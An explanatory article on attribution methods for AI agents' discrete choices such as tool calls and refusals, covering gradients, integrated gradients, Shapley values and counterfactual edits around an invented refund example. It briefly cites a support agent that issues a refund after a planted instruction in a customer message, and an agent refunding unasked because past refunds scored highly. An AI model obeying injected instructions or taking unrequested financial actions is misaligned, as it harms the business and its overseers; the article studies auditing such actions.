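# Explaining the discrete choices of AI agents: attribution for tool calls, refusals and other all-or-nothing decisions

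## What is there to explain when an agent picks one action?

An AI agent is a language model, or another learned policy, that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result before choosing the next. Many of its actions are tool calls, which are structured outputs that make outside software do something, such as search a database, send an email or issue a refund. Others are refusals, or the choice of one reply over another. These actions are all-or-nothing, so the agent either calls the refund tool or does not. A customer, developer or auditor who is surprised by the call will want to know why the agent made it.

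The usual technical answer is an attribution, which assigns parts of the input, the history or the model a share in producing an output. Researchers built most attribution methods for models that take one input and return one prediction, such as a classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT work. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that for an agent the question becomes why it took this action now rather than the alternatives, given its memory, tools and past observations. To explain an action, one therefore has to establish first what the agent had available and which part of its behavior needs explaining.

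### One step, from context to effect

When an agent answers a customer of an online shop, the surrounding software first assembles the model's context, a single text containing the shop's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the customer's message, any notes from memory and the results of earlier tool calls. The model processes the tool descriptions as text like the rest, so their wording can sway its choice just as the wording of the request can. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, which holds the standing instructions. The context can be long, as in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026), where part of the data consists of customer-service conversations of 5,385 to 15,690 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), with 16 to 43 tools available.

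From the context the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token it could write next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z(a) is the logit of token a, its probability is

p(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over every token b in the vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities as they were.

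The software then picks one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Tool calls come from the same loop. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) describes how the model writes the tool's name and arguments token by token, and the system then runs the tool and appends the result to the context. For the shop, the call might read `issue_refund(order_id="1182", amount=40)`. No money moves until the application recognizes the call, reads out the name and arguments and executes its own code, which OpenAI leaves to the developer. The next step begins from a context that includes the refund confirmation.

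### Where a smooth quantity turns into a choice

Suppose that only two tokens have a real chance of coming next: a marker that opens a tool call, with logit 5, and the first word of an ordinary reply, with logit 3. The margin, the score of the chosen option minus the score of its alternative, is 2, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Many systems simply take the top-ranked token, and here that is the call. Now lower the marker's logit to 3.1. Its probability falls to 0.52 and the output is still the call. Lower it by another 0.2 and the probability slips to 0.48, but the output is now a reply. A drop of 1.9 changed nothing that an observer could see, and a further drop of 0.2 changed everything. (The gradient, the rate at which an output responds to tiny changes of the input, is zero for such a choice almost everywhere.)

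Other systems sample, drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities. With the original logits, about 88 runs in 100 would produce a call and 12 would produce a reply, all from the same context. A recorded run is then a single draw, and it may be better to explain the probability than the draw.

Gong and colleagues measured both the decision to call a tool and the logit behind it in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with its preliminary reasoning switched off. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb, such as *write* and *discuss*. The model always opened a tool call with verbs of the first kind and never with verbs of the second, partly because Gong and colleagues kept only pairs in which changing the verb changed the decision. The average logit of the marker that opens a tool call was 32.28 in the first group and 25.11 in the second, a gap of about seven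 points on a continuous scale.

The choice between two tools behaves the same way. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gradually pushed the internal state of three models from the pattern typical of one tool toward the pattern typical of another. The similarity to each pattern changed smoothly, but the tool name the model wrote switched in one step for all four pairs of tools they plotted.

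A cut-off can also be applied outside the language model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a classifier that returns a score for each category of harmful content, along with yes-or-no flags. OpenAI leaves developers to decide what their application does with flagged content, such as filtering it or sending it to a human reviewer. Explaining why a message disappeared may therefore require the score, the threshold and the application's rule, none of which comes from the language model.

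Refusals add one more conversion, from prose to a label. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and used another language model as a judge to sort the replies into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. The judge labelled each reply by the content it provided, regardless of any stated agreement or refusal. It matched the human label on 95 of 100 test replies. Overall, the models complied fully in 17 percent of cases, complied partially in 4 percent and did not comply in 77 percent. A safety filter blocked the request in the other 2 percent.

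Labeling every reply as either a refusal or compliance requires a rule for partial cases. Under the written rules given to the judge in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the harmful content counts as complying, an answer on the topic that leaves out the actionable details counts as refusing, and a request for clarification can count as ambiguous. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators disagreed about answers that state a limitation and then help in part, all of which an automatic classifier had labeled as refusals. A small change in the text can therefore flip the label from "refuse" to "comply" if the labeling rules treat the two versions differently.

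A refusal can also come from a part of the system other than the model. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases: a classifier cuts off the reply, an input check returns an error, or the model itself writes that it will not help. Only the third is the model's choice, so studying the model's logits would not explain the other two.

### One action, several targets

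The target of an explanation is the exact thing it explains. The question "Why did the agent refund order 1182?" has at least five possible targets.

The first thing to explain is whether the agent called any tool at all. Gong and colleagues study only this question, which they reduce to whether the marker that opens a tool call is the top-ranked first token. They don't examine whether the model picks the right tool or fills in valid arguments. Sometimes application code determines whether a call is made, because developers who use OpenAI's interface can require a call, force one particular function or forbid calls altogether.

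Which tool the agent called is a different question, and the agent may make that choice at a different token. Wu and colleagues included four tools whose names begin with `get`, among them `get_weather` and `get_news`. Those two names share their first token, so an explanation of that token would not account for the choice between them.

The arguments of a tool call can have different origins from the choice of tool. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) describes each correct argument value by a source and a transformation. The agent copies a span of the conversation or a default from the tool's description, changes its format, or infers something new from it. A refund amount, for example, may come from an order record that had no influence on whether to refund. In other cases, the model does not supply the value. OpenAI advises developers to pass an order number by code when the application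 already knows it, and the model then makes no choice of order to explain. Arguments can also follow from the choice of tool. When Wu and colleagues shifted a model's choice from a translation tool to a music tool, the request to translate "hello" became a call with "hello" as the song. However, their attempts to control an argument value directly failed.

A fourth target is the probability of the action, or a score behind it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, divide an agent's history into user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories, and measure how each one changes the log-probability of the action that the agent took. This method detects influences too weak to change the action. It can also mix the targets above, because the log-probability of a whole call is a sum over its tokens. A note that contains the order number makes the exact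 call more likely, even if it doesn't make a refund more likely. The score can also change without changing the choice. In the customer-service conversations, Gong and colleagues edited the model's internal state and lowered the logit of the opening marker by 5.55 on average, but the edit suppressed only 36.7 percent of the calls.

The last thing to explain is the outcome that follows the action. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) runs each task three times: without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model free to decide. The first two runs show whether the tool helps and the third shows whether the model uses it. A model may call a tool that doesn't help with the task. A bad outcome can also originate before the call that carried it out. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a support agent that receives a customer message with a planted instruction to issue a refund.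 The agent checks the order, decides on a refund, and then calls the refund tool. Shah calls it a category error to blame the step that made the call, since the agent made the decision one step earlier.

### A refund to explain

A small invented case is useful for comparing methods because anyone can check the answers by hand. In this one, a support agent adds up points for the facts in its context and issues a refund when the total exceeds 4.5.

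| | Fact | Points |
|---|---|---|
| A | The customer asks for a refund | 3 |
| B | Memory holds high ratings for past refunds | 2 |
| C | The parcel is late | 2 |
| D | The customer is a long-standing member | 1 |

Each fact counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score is 3A + 2B + 2C + D. On the day in question, all four facts are present, so the score is 8 and the agent refunds the order.

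The scenario adapts an illustration by Qian and colleagues, in which a customer asks only for an update on a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund because it has a memory of earlier refunds scoring highly. The illustration was not one of the eight cases they tested. The points and the cut-off are invented, and a real language model doesn't keep a visible tally like this.

### Three kinds of question

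A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have flipped the agent's choice. For the refund, it identifies a fact or set of facts without which the agent would not have paid. The size of a change can be measured by the number of facts changed, the points they carry or the number of words someone would have to edit, and these measures can lead to different explanations. For agents, the change can also be outside the input. Chaduvula and colleagues extend the idea to alternative plans, tool calls and branches of a run.

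Shapley-style methods divide credit among causes by considering all combinations of them. They take their name from a 1953 paper on games with many players. A coalition is a subset of the facts, kept while the others are absent, so four facts form 16 coalitions, including the empty one. A value function gives each coalition a number, and a fact's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which the facts could be added. The value function could return 1 if the agent still refunds and 0 if not, or it could return the score itself, and these choices may divide the credit differently. The same method can be applied to an agent's tools. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) runs an agent with different subsets of its tools and computes each tool's importance from the responses, without access to the model's weights or gradients.

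Interventional methods set one variable and measure how the distribution of choices changes. The probability of a refund with the ratings removed from memory is written P(refund | do(B = 0)), where "do" marks a value the investigator imposed. This differs from searching the shop's records for cases where B happened to be absent. In those records, long-standing members might receive more refunds merely because they order more and so have more late parcels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to some reference distribution, and that these become causal only under assumptions that authors rarely state. Shah lists five operations on an agent's run: redraw an action from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or swap the model from some step onward. After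 each operation, the agent runs forward many times, because with sampling one rerun is only a single draw.

All of these methods alter something and observe what follows, so they overlap. A counterfactual search sets facts to new values until the choice flips. A coalition method sets several facts to "absent" at once, and Sarpong and Commey note that replacing absent features with reference values corresponds to a hard intervention. Shah's own tool uses all three families of method, since it redraws steps, compares the outcomes with the original run and splits credit with Shapley values. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) places it under "intervention-based counterfactual attribution", a heading that refers to only two of the families.

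They also share the difficulty of defining "absent". Each method measures contributions against a reference input, called its baseline, which someone has to choose. To remove fact C, an investigator could delete the sentence about the late parcel or replace it with a statement that the parcel arrived on time. The invented agent gives both versions zero points, but a language model may well respond to them differently.

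## Why does the gradient vanish, and can it be recovered?

The gradient of an output consists of one slope for each input. For the refund agent's score, 3A + 2B + 2C + D, the gradient is the list of points, 3, 2, 2 and 1. Gradient-based attribution applies this idea to neural networks. The investigator computes the slope of the output with respect to each input, often multiplies it by the input's value, and treats a larger result as a sign of greater influence. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, so the investigator computes a slope for each number and combines the slopes into one figure per token. The method takes little compute because a single backward pass, the calculation also used to train neural networks, gives the slopes for all tokens at once.

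Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show with a single variable how this can go wrong:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows how a gradient can vanish. ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0, so f(x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and x must deserve the credit because nothing else changed. But the function is flat, or saturated, at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0 and gives x no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues rule this out with an axiom called sensitivity, which requires that if two inputs differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive some credit.

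Multiplying all the slopes by a large number would not help. Suppose a second variable y adds 0.1y to the output and never saturates. At x = 2 and y = 1, x has contributed 1 and y only 0.1, but their slopes are 0 and 0.1, so the gradient ranks y above x however much the slopes are multiplied.

### Four ways to lose the slope

The refund agent pays only if the score exceeds 4.5, so its choice is a step function of the score. The slope of that function is 0 at a score of 8, and also at 4.4 and 4.6, and it is undefined at 4.5. A system that always takes the top-ranked token behaves the same way.

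A smooth probability can saturate. Suppose the agent refunds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score − 4.5))),

an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. At a score of 8, p is 0.971 and the slope, p(1 − p), is about 0.028. If the curve is four times steeper, the slope at the same score falls to about 0.0000033. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, derive the same factor for models with many options. Leaving aside terms that involve the other options, the slope of the chosen option's probability equals the slope of its logit times p(1 − p). The factor approaches 0 as p approaches 1, so the gradient is faintest for the choices a model makes most confidently.

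Sampling breaks the link differently, through a random draw. To make a tool call with probability 0.88, software can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and make the call if the number is below 0.88. If the draw is 0.40, slightly lowering the probability doesn't change the action. If the draw is 0.8799, slightly lowering the probability leads to a reply instead. The probability may have a well-defined slope, but there is no derivative through the draw to the action.

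An investigator can't compute a gradient through an external tool or a closed model. An order database returns unrelated records for numbers 1182 and 1183, and has no records for values in between. A closed model may well have useful gradients, but its owner doesn't expose them. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, note that the frontier chat interfaces on which agents run don't provide even the token probabilities. Resampling doesn't always make up for this, because repeated calls can be nearly all the same. In one family of models that they tested, 94 to 96 percent were identical.

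### Explaining the margin

The simplest fix for a step or a saturated probability is to explain the margin instead of the choice. The refund agent's margin is its score minus 4.5, which was 3.5 on the day in question, and its slopes are 3, 2, 2 and 1 everywhere. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) takes this approach with a classifier, attributing its logit in order to avoid the sigmoid's saturation.

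Using log-probability does little to restore the gradient for the option the agent chose. At a score of 8, the logarithm of the refund probability has a slope of 1 − p with respect to the score, which is 0.029. On the steeper curve, the slope is again about 0.0000033. The log-probability of the option the agent did not take keeps a substantial slope, about −1 on the original curve and −4 on the steeper one, so it can still serve as a target. Using log-probabilities instead of margins also changes the relative effects of deleting whole facts. On the original curve, deleting the customer's request lowers the log-probability of a refund by 0.44, and deleting the membership lowers it by 0.05. The ratio is nine to one, although the request contributes only three times as many points to the score as the membership, three compared with one.

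Only differences between logits matter in a language model, so the investigator has to subtract the logit of an alternative, and the explanation depends on which alternative they choose. For example, a customer's long membership might raise the logit of a refund relative to a refusal but lower it relative to store credit.

A suitable alternative can be hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures of small open-weight models on four benchmarks and tried to explain the logit difference between the first wrong token and a better one. They used a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the difference backward through the network under fixed sharing rules. Four language models proposed which token was the first wrong one, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. Substituting the better token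 had to put the run back on a correct course. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the better token's by more than 1, which corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

On GAIA2, a benchmark of agent tasks with contexts averaging 12,374 tokens, only 17 percent of 300 failures met these conditions, compared with 20 to 41 percent on the benchmarks for instruction following, mathematics and coding. Tan and colleagues conclude that the method is informative for some failures but doesn't apply to all. Their strict rule makes comparisons clean but excludes most of the agent failures, some of which may have had no single token that would have fixed them.

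### Adding up slopes along a path

Another repair keeps the probability as the target and collects slopes from the region where the output was still changing. Sundararajan and colleagues call their method integrated gradients. It starts at a baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up the slopes on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here α is the fraction of the path covered. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so x receives a credit of 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the function's values at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

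For the refund, take as baseline a case with none of the four facts. The score is then 8α along the path. Let g be the curve that turns a score into a probability, and let w_i be the points that fact i carries. The slope with respect to fact i is w_i g′(8α), and therefore

IG_i = w_i ∫₀¹ g′(8α) dα = (w_i / 8) × [g(8) − g(0)].

The steepness of the curve affects only the bracket, which is the same for all four facts, so their credits stay in the ratio 3:2:2:1 at any steepness. The credits are 0.36, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.12 on the gentler sigmoid, and 0.375, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125 on the steeper one.

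The result depends on the baseline. A feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input gets no credit, however much it matters. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0. If the baseline is also 0, the method assigns no importance to a fatal reading. A refund agent might likewise pay because no fraud warning is on file, and if the baseline has no warning either, its absence would get no credit. The same paper also describes averaging over many baselines, which replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline, although these correspond to no possible text.

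Software evaluates the slope at a finite number of points, so it can miss a steep rise that falls between them. If the refund curve is forty times steeper than the original sigmoid, ten evenly spaced points give credits that total 0.0002 instead of 1, because the nearest scores, 4.0 and 4.8, lie on either side of the jump at 4.5. Sixteen points give a total of 5, because one of them lands exactly on 4.5 and counts for far too much. A hundred points give the correct total of 1.00.

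Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to compare the total with the actual change in output and to add points if the two differ. They usually needed 20 to 300 points to come within 5 percent, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. No number of points is enough for a true step, because every slope on the path is 0 or undefined. The 3:2:2:1 split comes from the curve that replaced the step.

Attribution methods also differ in how they divide each small change along the path, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares several on this basis. Integrated gradients divides each change roughly in proportion to the slopes. Important Direction Gradient Integration uses the squares of the slopes, which would split the refund 9:4:4:1 and give half the credit to the customer's request. Both sets of credits sum to the correct total. Sarpong and Commey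 argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Plateaus along the path

A model's output can be nearly flat along most of a path. Miglani and colleagues examined three image classifiers on 2,500 pictures. In one, Inception-v3, the logit of the correct class completed 90 percent of its rise within the first 28 percent of the path, on average. Yet the credits computed from the remaining, nearly flat stretch were about 2.5 times as large as those computed from the first stretch.

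This is possible because large positive and negative credits can cancel. Individual pixels can have steep slopes in opposite directions on the plateau, even though the credits there add up to only a tenth of the logit's rise. The credits from the early stretch also better identified which pixels mattered when removed. *EAP-GP* (2025) addresses the same saturation problem in gradient methods for finding important connections inside a model. The refund agent can't show the effect because all four of its facts push in the same direction.

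*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each slope by how fast the output is changing at that point on the path, so plateaus contribute nothing. It also places more points where the output rises fastest. In one example, 50 points placed this way worked as well as 600 evenly spaced ones. On 5,000 images and three networks, the method did better than ordinary integrated gradients and three other variants in all twelve comparisons.

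Weighting a path generally breaks completeness, however, as *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows. Walker and colleagues argue that their method keeps it when the output never falls along the path, but completeness fails for the refund agent, whose output never falls. The credits keep the ratio 3:2:2:1, so they rank the facts correctly. But they total 1.3 on the gentler sigmoid and 5.3 on the steeper one, while the probability rises by no more than 1, so they are not shares of that rise.

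The path can also be curved. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) stresses that the path determines which regions of the model enter the explanation. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) trained a small classifier whose output was nearly constant except at the boundary between two classes. Straight paths gave very different credits to some points with nearly the same output, depending on how much of each path ran through the steep region at the boundary. They route the path around steep regions and require the absolute sizes of the credits to add up to the change in output, so positive and negative credits can't cancel.

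That requirement seems too strict when the evidence really conflicts. If one fact adds 2 points to a score and a fraud warning subtracts 2, every path from "both absent" to "both present" gives them attributions of +2 and −2. The absolute values add up to 4, although the score is unchanged.

Integrated gradients gives no credit to any input when its whole path lies on a plateau. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) give the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the point (0, 0), where the output and both slopes are 0. With (−1, −1) as the baseline, the whole path is flat, so integrated gradients returns 0 for both variables, even though raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. Smooth functions have the same problem, with tiny numbers instead of zeros.

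When neither the empty context nor the real one triggers a tool call, the output is 0 at both ends of the path, so integrated gradients has no change to divide among the inputs. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable, but the result is of little use to an auditor who asks why the agent did *not* call the tool. The output may stay at 0 along the whole path even if one more sentence in the context would have triggered the call.

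Pramanik and colleagues also measure curvature (the rate at which the slopes change) and the shift in the model's next-token probabilities when they mask a token. They multiply a weighted sum of the two by an estimate of how much information flows from that token to the prediction. Curvature doesn't help in their own ReLU example, because it is 0 there as well. Masking makes a finite change, so it can cross a threshold, but it only tests the effect of removing something.

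On one text benchmark with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, their method scored 10.3 on a measure of how well the credits predict the effect of changing the input. The best other method scored 2.05, and integrated gradients scored 1.87. The tests covered next-word prediction, not tool calls, and the method takes more time and memory, especially on long contexts.

### Smoothing the choice

A step has no useful slope, so the investigator can instead measure the slope of the share of refunds among many slightly altered cases. Suppose the investigator adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the value of each fact and reruns the refund agent many times. About 95 percent of the altered cases still end in a refund, and that share has a slope of 0.048 with respect to the score. With a standard deviation of 0.1, practically every case ends in a refund and the slope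 vanishes again, so the slope depends on how much noise the investigator adds.

The investigator has to average the choices over noisy inputs before differentiating. SmoothGrad, a common method for images, instead averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. This can steady a noisy gradient, but for a true step those gradients are all zero, and so is their average. The investigator can still estimate the slope of the smoothed choice from the choices alone. For each run, the investigator multiplies the outcome (1 for a refund, 0 otherwise) by the noise added to a given fact, then averages the products and divides by the variance of the noise. The slope is positive if refunds tend to occur when the noise raises the fact's value. This method requires no access to the model's internals, but it takes many runs because the choice changes in only about one in twenty.

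Half a sentence about a late parcel makes little sense, so for text it is more natural to delete facts at random. The slope for a fact is then the refund rate with that fact minus the refund rate without it, while the other facts come and go. If each fact stays with probability 0.5, the slopes are 0.625 for the request, 0.375 each for the ratings and the late parcel, and 0.125 for the membership. If each stays with probability 0.9, they are 0.261, 0.171, 0.171 and 0.081. The request counts for five times as much as the membership in one set and about three times as much in the other, even though the agent is the same. (Shapley values also average over deletions, but with weights that don't require a deletion rate.)

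Sampling from a language model also smooths its choice, because the share of runs in which it makes a given call, measured over many runs, varies smoothly with the logits. This helps little when the model makes the same call almost every time.

### Borrowing a gradient from another model

When the acting model is closed, an investigator can compute gradients in a different one. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give a small open-weight model an agent's recorded history, the action the agent took and an auditor's question about one part of that action. For an airline agent, that part might be the decision to cancel a reservation or the reservation number it used. The question covers only one part because the two can have different origins.

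Liu and colleagues use a template to turn the auditor's question into an alternative action. If the auditor asks where a value came from, the alternative is to act without committing to that value. If the auditor asks which policy applied, the alternative is to hold off and meet the policy's conditions first. They then give the small model the actual action and the alternative as options A and B and have it choose which should come next. The target is the margin between the two answers. Since a model may be biased toward one letter, they swap the labels in a second prompt and average the two margins.

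This takes two forward passes, and one backward pass then gives the slopes for every token in the history. Liu and colleagues add up the absolute slopes within each token and give more weight to tokens whose embeddings resemble the words of the question. They then add up the scores within each step of the history and divide by the square root of the step's length, so that long messages don't score high just because they are long. Because absolute slopes have no sign, a passage that made the action less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

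A3Bench tests the method with 1,396 questions about actions that two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-9B, took in simulated customer service and office tasks. The questions concern the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the spread of an earlier failure or the source of unsafe behavior. Each has one correct source step, and most also have several steps that carry information from the source to the action. A language model proposed these labels and human reviewers checked them. The reviewers flagged 17.6 percent of the cases because another step could plausibly count as the source, and settled them by discussion.

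Liu and colleagues compared their method with two others that delete parts of the history and measure how much the action's log-probability changes. Leave-one-out removes one step at a time. ContextCite removes random sets of steps and fits a simple linear model to the results. The table gives the percentage of 1,041 test questions for which each method ranked the correct source first.

| Small model | Query-conditioned gradient | Leave-one-out | ContextCite |
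|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.8 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 57.3 | 32.5 | 37.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.5 | 34.3 | 36.9 |

With Qwen3.5-2B, leave-one-out ranked the source first most often, but the gradient method more often had it in the top three (71 percent, against 62 percent for leave-one-out). The gradient method took 2 to 3 seconds per question. Leave-one-out and ContextCite took 10 to 16 seconds, because leave-one-out needed about 41 forward passes and ContextCite needed 64.

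The comparison is slightly uneven because only the gradient method received the auditor's question. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues also ran a plain gradient of the action's log-probability without the question. They scored each method by the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct source, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The plain gradient scored 0.55 with Granite and 0.57 with SmolLM3, ahead of the better deletion method at 0.49 and 0.50. With Qwen it scored only 0.37, while leave-one-out scored 0.56, so the gradient's advantage over deletion depends on the small model. Contrasting the action with an alternative derived from the question raised the gradient's score by between 0.09 and 0.13 on all three models.

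The full system combines all three small models. If they agree on the source, the system accepts their answer; otherwise, a fourth small model chooses among their top candidates. The system found the correct source in 64.5 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that Liu and colleagues asked directly, found it in 60.4 percent, though the confidence intervals overlap.

The averages combine very different results for different types of question. On questions about policy, the system was right 86 percent of the time and Claude 54 percent. On questions about the origin of values, the system was right 37 percent of the time and Claude 68 percent. In most of its errors on origin questions, the system pointed to a later mention of the right value. In one case, an agent found the ZIP code 77242 in an old order and then used it in two address changes. When asked where the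 code in the second change came from, the system pointed to the first change instead of the order.

Liu and colleagues make clear that these labels mark sources in the visible history, not causes inside the acting model. An annotator can see that the ZIP code first appeared in an old order, but not whether the model copied it from there or from the later change. In their results on actions by Qwen3.5-9B, gradients from two Granite models ranked the sources better than Qwen3.5-9B's own gradients, although the Granite models reproduced its actions much less often. If the benchmark measured what caused the model's actions, its own gradients should have had an advantage. A good score on A3Bench shows that a method finds the passages a careful reader would find. That saves an auditor time, but it doesn't show that the agent would have acted differently without those passages.

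Stand-in models can also be used to predict whether a tool call is correct, without claiming to explain it. Zhao and colleagues have a small open model score each call by the log-probabilities the model assigns to it. One of their scores compares the log-probability of the call's argument values with and without the user's request. An operator can use this score to decide which refunds to check, but a low score means only that the request did little to raise the small model's probability for those values.

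### When the score does not explain the choice

All of these repairs replace the choice with something smoother and explain the replacement. Sometimes that is enough, as when a developer wants to know which passages pushed an agent toward a refund. The developer can tell directly from the gradients of the margin, provided that the gradients come from the model that acted and that the margin compares the refund with the alternative the developer has in mind.

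Integrated gradients splits the credit for the refund 3:2:2:1 among the four facts whether the cut-off is 0.5, 4.5 or 7.5, provided the curve's steepness affects all four equally. The split therefore doesn't show which facts were needed for the refund. At a cut-off of 0.5, any one fact would have been enough. At 7.5, the agent would have needed all four, so the membership would have been as necessary as the request, despite receiving only one-eighth of the credit.

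A margin can also compare the chosen action with the wrong alternative. If the agent nearly offered store credit, explaining why it chose a refund over an ordinary reply is of little use. When actions are sampled, the agent may also take one that its scores did not favor. If it had a 12 percent chance of replying and did reply, its logits explain why a tool call was likely, and random sampling accounts for the rest.

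For a score as simple as the refund agent's, we can at least compare the credits with the margin. The margin is 3.5 points and no single fact contributes more than 3, so the agent would have paid even without the customer's request, which has the largest share of the credit under every method above.

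## What would have made the agent choose differently?

The agent would not have paid if both the customer's request and the high ratings for past refunds had been missing. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it does not measure how much each fact contributed to the decision.

Let x be the actual context, f(x) the agent's choice, and d(x, x′) a measure of the distance between two contexts. The explanation is the solution to

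minimize d(x, x′) over x′ in E(x), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where E(x) is the set of edited contexts that the investigator is willing to consider. If the question is why the agent paid a refund and didn't offer store credit, the condition becomes f(x′) = store credit. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discussed such explanations as a way for people to understand automated decisions, contest them and get a different result next time. In a typical example, a bank's model would have approved an applicant whose monthly income was $500 higher.

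The investigator can run the agent on edited contexts and observe whether its choice changes. This requires no gradient, so it also works on closed models and across external tools. Small edits may leave the choice unchanged, but the method still works as long as some edits are large enough to cross the threshold.

The drawback is the number of runs. Four facts allow 15 deletions, which is manageable. A history of 40 steps, about the average in the A3Bench tests, allows 40 single deletions, 780 pairs and more than a trillion combinations in all. If the agent samples its actions, each edit also has to be run several times. For example, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses prompt edits to investigate unexpected behavior, measures the effect of each edit over 30 responses.

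### Choosing the edits

Deleting a fact and replacing it can lead to different explanations. If the investigator deletes the statement that the parcel was late from the refund agent's context, the score falls from 8 to 6 and the agent still pays. Suppose, though, that a statement that the parcel arrived on time would contribute −2 points. Replacing the original statement with this one would lower the score from 8 to 4, and the agent would not pay. An investigator who only deletes would conclude that the late delivery made no difference by itself, while one who replaces would conclude that it decided the case, and both would be right about the edit they made.

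Some explanations require adding something to the agent's context. A fraud warning worth −4 points would have stopped the refund, but a search that only deletes parts of the context can't find it. Additions matter most when an agent did *not* make a call, because whatever would have triggered the call may be missing from the context.

The edited context should also be one the agent could plausibly encounter. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues point out in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (2024) that deleting arbitrary words often leaves ungrammatical sentences, unlike the text a model normally processes. If the agent's choice then changes, the broken grammar may be the reason. Their software uses a sentence's grammatical structure to decide which words must be removed together. In "intense pain in the neck", it can remove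 "intense" alone but must remove "in" and "neck" together.

The parts of an agent's history depend on each other. If an investigator deletes a tool's result but keeps the call that requested it, the agent receives a history that would rarely occur in normal use. Deleting an order record can also leave later messages that refer to an order that doesn't appear earlier in the history.

A language model can write more natural edits. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model labels a text, rewrites it as little as possible so that the label should flip, and then labels the rewritten text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes experiments in which models had to revise data about a house just enough to change their own answer, and concludes that such self-generated explanations are unreliable. A model's suggested edit therefore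 needs to be tested by running the agent on it.

### Which facts did the refund need?

In the refund case, the score is 5 without the request, 6 without the ratings or without the late parcel, and 7 without the membership, so the agent pays the refund every time. If the target is the choice itself, leave-one-out therefore gives every fact an attribution of zero. The refund is overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes and the agent would still pay it if any one of them were removed.

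Deleting two facts at a time gives a different picture.

| Facts deleted | Score left | Does the agent pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Request and ratings (AB) | 3 | No |
| Request and late parcel (AC) | 3 | No |
| Request and membership (AD) | 4 | No |
| Ratings and late parcel (BC) | 4 | No |
| Ratings and membership (BD) | 5 | Yes |
| Late parcel and membership (CD) | 5 | Yes |

The minimal flipping sets are AB, AC, AD and BC. Deleting any one of these sets stops the refund, but deleting only part of it does not. If distance is the number of facts deleted, all four are equally near the actual case. If it is the number of points deleted, AD and BC are the nearest, at 4 points each. If it is the number of words deleted, the nearest set depends on how long each passage is.

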